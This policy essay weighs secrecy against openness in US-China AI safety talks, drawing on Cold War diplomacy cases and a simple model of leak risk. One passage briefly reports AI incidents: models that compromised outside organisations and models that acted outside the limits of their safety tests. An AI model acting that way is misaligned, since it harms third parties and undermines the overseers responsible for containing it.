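The same remarks give Beijing a reason to say little. Suppose a Chinese engineer mentions that a full set of safety tests took three weeks because the laboratory was short of chips. An American safety expert would hear a practical problem, but an export control official, who might work in the same Commerce Department, would learn that the controls were working and where to tighten them. A Chinese engineer who explained how a model had learned to refuse dangerous requests might also give the Americans evidence for their accusations about distillation.

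This is worse because China is behind the United States. Kimmel compares the situation with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building up its forces rather than negotiating limits while it has fewer weapons than the United States. Revealing how far behind it is may encourage the Americans to press their advantage, and revealing an unexpected strength may lead to new controls.

Secrecy can also hurt China, because a rival that knows little may assume the worst. Guest and Williams found that two mathematical models of technology races give different results on whether openness helps. In the older model, each side takes more risks when it knows how far the other has got. In the newer one, this happens only if a small lead makes winning much more likely. Many American policymakers believe that AI is that kind of race, which gives both governments a reason to be careful about sharing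 scores and forecasts, but a much weaker reason to withhold what they do when a test goes wrong.

The two sides could limit how much intelligence they gather from each other in the talks by exchanging the same written questions in advance and letting each government decide what to answer. Chinese officials could then check a reply with the ministries that deal with chips and the armed forces before sending it. The replies would be less candid than a conversation between engineers, but engineers would be less likely to give away a secret by accident.

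## The argument for keeping the talks quiet, tested on the cases

Rivals have talked about dangerous technology with very different amounts of publicity. The table compares eleven cases by what outsiders could learn at the time. Two of the cases, President Kennedy's promise to take American missiles out of Turkey and Henry Kissinger's trip to Beijing, had little to do with safety measures, but they are the usual examples of secret diplomacy that worked.

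| Case | Existence public? | Participants public? | Content public? | Result public? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey, 1962 | No | No | No | No | Soviet missiles left Cuba, and American ones left Turkey in 1963 |
| Nuclear weapon locks, 1961–63 | Yes, in a speech and an article | The speaker | The idea, but not the designs | No joint result | Soviet coded controls years later; the link is uncertain |
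| Kissinger in Beijing, 1971 | Not until he was home | Not until he was home | No | The invitation to Nixon, but not the assurances on Taiwan | Nixon's visit in 1972 and full relations in 1979 |
| Naval reviews under the 1972 agreement | Yes | In part | Mostly no | The agreement, but not the reviews | Reviews continued through later crises |
| Nuclear laboratories, 1994–99 | Yes, but few people knew | In part | Mostly no | A few papers | A joint demonstration, then collapse |
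| Brookings-Tsinghua, since 2019 | Not in the first years | Later | Mostly no | A glossary and articles | Agreed on human control of nuclear launches before the presidents did |
| AI company staff in Geneva, 2023 | Not until 2024 | Only the organisations | In outline, later | No | No known agreement |
| Scientists' dialogues (IDAIS), since 2023 | Yes | The signatories | Not the discussion | Signed statements | Red lines on paper, but no law |
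| Official talks in Geneva, 2024 | Yes | The delegation leaders | Mostly no | Two separate readouts | No second round |
| The Lima sentence, 2023–24 | Yes | Sullivan and Wang | Not the drafts | Yes | Both presidents endorsed it |
| Bessent and He, 2026 | Yes | The lead officials | Mostly no | A few sentences | An incident channel, agreed in principle |

Secret meetings produced some of the best results and some of the poorest. Kissinger returned with an invitation that changed the Cold War, but nobody has described any agreement reached by the company staff who met in Geneva. The naval agreement, the Lima sentence and the incident channel came from discreet talks whose results were published.

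The table may overstate how well secrecy works, because negotiators write memoirs about secret talks that succeed, while secret talks that fail may never come to light. It may also understate it, because governments tend to hide talks on the hardest subjects, and those talks would often fail anyway.

### The case for discretion, and who makes it

The argument for discretion rests on five claims about publicity:

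- It raises audience costs, so leaders avoid talks that might fail.
- It invites issue linkage, because everyone with a complaint about the other country wants it on the agenda.
- It makes experts recite official positions.
- It exposes sensitive information.
- It endangers the people who take part.

Guest and colleagues came close to making this case for AI in 2023, but only for unofficial meetings. They added that a good proposal can become controversial because of who suggested it, so hiding who made it may help.

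Few people have called for secret talks on AI in 2025 or 2026. The clearest recent defender of privacy is David Edelman, who told Brookings that deniability helps governments use the unofficial dialogue. Others have argued mainly about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between experts, but would postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Both proposals depend on regular meetings, which are hard to hide for long.

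Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) advised low but not zero expectations for the September summit. That suggests leaders could reduce audience costs without secrecy by promising little in advance, because they would then have less to explain if the talks failed.

The heads of the American companies have made their case in public. At the UN Security Council meeting where Amodei proposed verified agreements, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting, according to Roytburg. Both ideas require governments to be more open, at least with each other, than they are in an ordinary diplomatic channel.

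### Leaders who fear looking weak

Scholars of crises used to think that leaders gained by making threats in public. A leader who threatens a rival in front of voters will look weak if they don't follow through, so the rival has a reason to believe the threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) pointed out that the rival has an audience too, so a public threat also makes giving way more humiliating. A private threat is less believable but easier to give in to, and in Kurizaki's model it can work just as well.

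Kurizaki's example is a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. In 1902 and 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he might use force if a tribunal didn't settle the line. The British judge on the tribunal sided with the Americans, and the British government never had to discuss publicly whether a threat had played a part.

The same reasoning applies to concessions made without threats. It fits the Lima sentence, because China could drop its objection without defending each change of wording. It also fits Treasury Secretary Bessent's statements in September 2026. The Center for American Progress (2026), which urged the administration to test whether China was willing to talk, reported that he told a public event on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Twelve days later Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He that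 the two governments warn each other of AI incidents.

But Bessent then described that proposal to reporters himself and suffered no visible political damage. Few Americans would punish a president for asking China to call when something goes wrong, but many in Congress would punish one who traded chips for promises about safety. Audience costs are therefore a good reason to keep drafts of a difficult concession private, but not to hide an agreement to report accidents.

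Leaks in 2026 did little damage. After The Wall Street Journal's report in May, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead the AI talks. The spokesperson had "no information available at this time", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The presidents agreed on a dialogue a week later. Reuters' report in September did not stop the New York talks either. These leaks revealed only that talks might take place, and a leaked draft on chips might have done more harm.

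Publicity can also help two leaders agree. In 1969 Japan's prime minister, Sato Eisaku, wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which it had controlled since the Second World War, without nuclear weapons. President Nixon had decided to do this but kept his decision secret, presumably hoping Japan would offer more. Sato refused to set a date for a summit until he had some assurance. Then The New York Times reported Nixon's decision, and a White House aide told a Japanese diplomat much the same. Schaller, in *The Nixon 'Shocks' And U.S.-Japan Strategic Relations, 1969-74*, concluded that these leaks helped the two sides cooperate, even though Nixon used them to justify wiretaps.

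A friendly public line can be useful in itself, and wholly secret talks would give up that benefit. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) uses a formal model to show that a government can reassure a rival by keeping up a friendly public line, because this is harder for a government with hostile plans. If Xi tells Chinese officials and citizens that China shares these dangers with the United States, his ministries will find it harder to treat every American safety proposal as a trap.

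The level of the talks also matters. The political scientist Eric Min, writing about a proposed meeting between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, warned that talks which start at the top are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into posturing. He thought lower-ranking officials should work out the issues in private first. The September 2026 summit partly followed this pattern, since Bessent and He had already discussed the incident channel.

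### Chips behind closed doors

Publicity does attract extra demands. In June 1971, the day before American and Japanese officials signed the agreement on Okinawa, Senator Strom Thurmond complained in a speech that Japan was asking for a big favour and offering nothing on textiles in return.

Yet Nixon and Kissinger had made the same link in secret almost two years earlier. Nixon was indebted to American textile companies, which had given generously to his 1968 campaign, and he wanted Japan to limit its exports of synthetic cloth. Kissinger negotiated through Sato's private envoy, an academic named Wakaizumi Kei, whom he called "Mr. Yoshida". Kissinger made clear that Nixon would settle the question of nuclear weapons on Okinawa once Japan settled the textile question. Secrecy made this bargain easier to strike, because Japanese manufacturers and most of the ministries concerned didn't know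 about it and couldn't object.

The official AI talks in Geneva in 2024 also count against the claim that privacy prevents linkage, since the Chinese officials brought up chips in private.

A published agenda might protect AI talks from linkage better than secrecy would. MacCarthy and Schonander's agenda, for example, leaves out chips and Chinese access to American models, a subject that the industry analyst Paul Triolo calls "politically radioactive". If China accepted such an agenda and both governments announced it, an American official could answer a demand for chips by pointing to it. In secret talks, the official would have to refuse each demand and might sometimes be tempted to accept.

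### What people say without an audience

In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modeled negotiators who act for a public that can't be sure whose side they are on. If the public can watch, a negotiator can show their loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a softer one would have produced a better deal. If both negotiators do this, the talks are more likely to fail. Behind closed doors they have nobody to impress, but the public is also less able to notice a negotiator who is giving too much away.

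*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* describes a related problem. Voters or ministers often can't judge how well their negotiator reads the other side, so when they can watch the whole process, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look like skilled ones.

A rule that opens meetings to the public can also move the real discussion elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines three decades of meetings in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member countries negotiate. It argues that as formal sessions open up, ministers have a reason to take sensitive subjects to informal breaks. If Congress insisted on a transcript of every session between Bessent and He, they would probably settle more over dinner, leaving less of a record than before.

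Several of the cases, including the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the yearly naval reviews, support the claim that privacy makes people franker. But privacy was not enough to make the 2024 Geneva talks frank. The Chinese delegation included officials from six ministries and other state or party bodies, and any official who admitted a weakness would have done so in front of the others. A smaller meeting may do more to help a Chinese official speak frankly than the absence of journalists.

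Openness can also make a meeting's conclusions more persuasive. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. According to Guest and colleagues, the main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists had made the recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss the conference as secretive. The example doesn't apply to official talks, since the biologists were not speaking for rival governments. It does apply to the scientists' dialogues on AI, whose members have found a workable compromise by talking among themselves and then publishing a signed statement.

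### Keeping secrets from whom?

Keeping reporters out of the talks doesn't keep secrets from the Chinese officials in the room. If the worry is that China will learn how to build a better model, American experts have to withhold that information during the meeting. The United States did this with nuclear weapon locks in 1962, when it published the idea but kept the designs secret.

Singer would likewise let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts the testers use to extract sensitive data. Officials would need to respect such limits whether the talks were secret or public.

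Secrecy is more useful against outsiders who could misuse what the two governments tell each other. In Beijing in 1971, Kissinger gave Premier Zhou Enlai intercepted communications and satellite pictures of Soviet facilities along China's border. He could hardly have done this in public, because the Soviet Union would have learned what American satellites could see and which messages the Americans could read. Similarly, if an American official publicly warned China about a flaw in banking software that both countries use, any criminal who read the warning could exploit the flaw until programmers repaired it.

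But much of what the governments might discuss about AI accidents is already public, so officials would give little away by discussing it. Welch listed several cases besides the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July 2026, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

### Protecting the people who take part

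Experts can lose their reputations for meeting a rival country's experts, as nuclear scientists in the United States and China did because of the Cox report of 1999. Withholding names is a sensible precaution for people whose careers are at risk. It is less useful to Chinese scholars, who have more to fear from officials in Beijing than from newspapers, and whose government knows about the meetings anyway.

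Anonymity also has disadvantages for the participants. Guest and colleagues noted that people may gain credibility when others see them working on safety, which would give them more influence at home. Experts whose participation is secret also can't easily speak up for the talks. Being named seems less dangerous than it was a few years ago. By September 2026, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) openly described an informal network of unofficial talks among think tanks and universities, even though the two governments were then quarrelling over distillation and chips. Organisers could let each participant decide whether to appear on a public list.

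### A small model of the risk of a leak

If open talks fail, everyone will see it. A leader who chooses secret talks instead may hide a failure completely, but will have more to explain if somebody reveals it. The following model illustrates this choice with invented numbers.

Let *p* be the chance that the talks succeed, and *b* the value of success to the leader. If open talks fail, the leader pays a political cost *c*. If secret talks fail and someone reveals them, the leader pays a larger cost *C*, for the failure and for having hidden it. Let *q* be the chance of such a leak. On average, the leader can expect:

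- from open talks, *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- from secret talks, *pb* − (1 − *p*)*qC*

The two expressions differ only in their last terms, so secret talks are better only if *qC* is less than *c*, which means *q* must be below *c*/*C*. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *C* is 10.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Open talks | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 | −1.2 |
| Secret talks, 20 per cent chance of a leak | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 | 0.4 |
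| Secret talks, 30 per cent chance | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 | −0.4 |
| Secret talks, 50 per cent chance | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | −2 |
| No talks | | 0 |

Secret talks are better than open ones if the chance of a leak is below 40 per cent, but better than no talks only if it is below 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, a leader who cared only about these downsides would not hold talks.

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each person had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the talks, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent with ten people and about 45 per cent with 30. Nixon could leave most of his government out of the approach to China, but an AI incident channel would need officials from several departments, staff at several companies and people on duty at night, so more than 30 people would soon know.

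The model gives secret and open talks the same chance of success, which supporters of secrecy dispute. If secrecy raised that chance from 20 to 30 per cent, secret talks would be worth −0.5 even with a 50 per cent chance of a leak, which is worse than no talks but better than open ones. The cases can't show how much secrecy affects the chance of success, because the secret and open talks differed in so many other ways.

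The model also leaves out discreet talks, in which the public knows that officials are meeting but not what they say. A leak can't cause a scandal by revealing the meeting itself, so its cost should be lower than *C*, unless the officials have privately offered something that would anger people at home.

### Kissinger's trip and the allies

In December 1970 Pakistan's ambassador brought Kissinger a handwritten message from Zhou. The ambassador had no permission to leave it, so he dictated it while Kissinger wrote it down. The White House sent unsigned answers on paper without a letterhead, and didn't tell the rest of the government. The following April, Zhou repeated that China was willing to receive an American envoy "publicly", according to the text of his message in TIME's *The China Connection*, which printed part of Kissinger's memoirs. In a passage quoted in China Daily's *Memoirs shed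 light on Nixon's Beijing visit*, Nixon recalled that he preferred to begin with a secret visit. So the Americans chose secrecy, and China might have accepted a public visit.

Nixon had a good reason for secrecy, because Taiwan's strong supporters in Congress and in his own party could have organised against the trip before he had anything to show for it. Japan was a victim of the secrecy, but its ambassador in Washington, Ushiba Nobuhiko, said that Japanese officials envied Nixon's freedom to make such a move, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. A Japanese prime minister would have had to consult his party and cabinet first, and somebody would have leaked the plan.

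But the approach to China survived a leak of other American secrets. Shortly before Kissinger left, newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, thousands of pages of secret documents about the Vietnam War. Kissinger feared China would decide that the American government couldn't keep a secret, but he later wrote that the leak had not impeded the approach. China feared a Soviet attack and badly wanted a counterweight, so secrecy may have made the trip easier and faster without being essential.

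Nixon's secrecy hurt America's allies. In early July 1971, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird assured Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that the United States planned no basic change in its China policy. On 15 July, Sato came out of a cabinet meeting that had just reaffirmed Japan's support for Taiwan and learned that Nixon was about to announce a visit to Beijing. TIME reported that summer that Sato had three minutes' notice, partly because the message took time to transmit and decode. An earlier Japanese ambassador to Washington had repeatedly dreamed that the United States changed its China policy without telling Japan. When Nobuhiko Ushiba, the ambassador in 1971, heard the news by telephone, he cried out that the nightmare had happened. The American ambassador in Tokyo learned of the visit from the radio.

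Australia got little more warning. Its ambassador found out on the day of the broadcast and sent his prime minister an emergency telegram (Plimsoll 1971, *Cablegram to Canberra*). Three days later Japan's ambassador, Ushiba, told an American official that he accepted the reasons for secrecy, but that Sato's opponents would say the United States had pulled the rug out from under him.

Most of this damage came from the late notice. Kissinger was already home, so calling Sato a day earlier could not have endangered the trip. Nixon had noted that the White House would tell "certain allied governments" before his broadcast, according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. After Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, however, American diplomats briefed Japanese leaders before Nixon had addressed the American public, according to the State Department's *November 1971–December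 1972*. Kissinger also told Sato in advance about his next trip, as he reported in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

Allies have a lot at stake in talks about AI. Japan and the Netherlands limit their sales of chip-making machines to China, partly because the United States asked them to, and they would be furious to learn that it had secretly offered China easier access to chips. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* notes that countries seem more likely to settle disputes at the World Trade Organization when they negotiate in private, but that privacy also lets them make deals at the expense of countries left out of the talks. Poorer countries that rely on free Chinese models could suffer in the same way if the United States and China privately agreed to restrict those models.

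### Promises made in secret

Sato's textile deal shows how secrecy can help a leader make a promise that it then prevents him from keeping. He accepted Nixon's terms in 1969 without consulting Japan's textile manufacturers or its trade ministry, because he didn't want to look as though he had sold out an industry to get Okinawa back. But he needed those same people to carry out the promise, and they refused to honour a bargain they had not known about. Nixon believed he had Sato's word. After a second promise in 1970 also came to nothing, he spoke privately of a Japanese "betrayal", and in 1971 he threatened to impose quotas.

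The agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent announced in November 2026, could fail in the same way. If Xi agreed to something before the Chinese armed forces had approved it, the generals who would have to change their weapons might carry on as before. Without an agreed text, the Americans could not point to any wording that China had violated.

Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that secret promises can be believable, although in theory a rival should ignore them because they are easy to make. A leader who faces strong opposition at home takes a real risk by reassuring an enemy in secret, because the enemy could publish the promise and cause a scandal, and taking that risk shows good faith. Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and on the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization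 that led to the Oslo agreement of 1993.

This method would work for only some promises about AI. If Trump secretly promised to relax chip controls, Xi could embarrass him by revealing it, so Xi would have some reason to trust the promise. Secrecy would not make a promise to report runaway agents more credible, because revealing it would embarrass nobody. The method also suits American promises better than Chinese ones, because Xi controls the press at home and could dismiss an American revelation as a lie.

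Exposure would also hurt only the person who made the promise. Kissinger told Zhou in July 1971 that he expected the two countries to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term. Nixon resigned in 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford, couldn't break with Taiwan without enraging conservative Republicans. China had to wait until 1979 for diplomatic relations. A private assurance from Trump about AI would be just as uncertain once he left office.

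### Scrutiny, and some replies

Soon after the trip Kissinger told Ushiba that there were no surprises in his talks with the Chinese and "no secret deals", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In his memoirs he wrote that Taiwan had come up only briefly in the first session, but Burr (2002), in *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*, found that about nine of the 46 pages in the record of that session deal with Taiwan. Kissinger had told Zhou that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence and would withdraw two-thirds of its forces there after the Vietnam War. The voters who might have objected had re-elected Nixon almost 30 years before the government declassified most of these papers in 2001.

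Voters have an even stronger claim to know about promises on AI, because the companies involved could profit from them and the public would suffer if they failed. A secret programme also has few people to defend it, as the nuclear scientists discovered in 1999. Secrecy gets riskier the longer it lasts. At an event described by Tufts University, Mikhail Troitskiy, a scholar of negotiation, applied these lessons to the American attempts to end the war in Ukraine. Early privacy can build trust and make more solutions possible, but if it lasts too long, the public may feel blindsided and reject the deal. Opponents can also leak true or false details to disrupt the talks.

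One reply from supporters of discretion is that officials can brief members of Congress in private. Since 1972 the Case Act has required presidents to send international agreements to Congress, and it lets them send secret ones to the foreign affairs committees alone. In 2022 Congress extended the requirement to some important non-binding texts. The law doesn't cover ongoing talks, though, so lawmakers would have to ask about those. Briefings also protect a programme only weakly, because a lawmaker who has promised to keep the details secret can't use them to defend it in public.

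Publishing the results but not the transcripts would do more. For the incident channel, the two governments could publish the list of events they have agreed to report, the name of the office on each side, and the number of alerts and test messages each year, while keeping the alerts themselves private. Independent reviewers with access to classified information could tell Congress whether the channel worked and whether anyone had given away too much. Allies could get the results a day or two before the public.

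Chinese citizens have no Congress to ask questions for them, so published results matter even more in China. After the Cox report, General Qian asked in vain for an American letter saying that the nuclear exchanges had been legal and useful. If the two governments want AI experts to take the same risk, they could sign such a statement at the start, while they are still on good terms.
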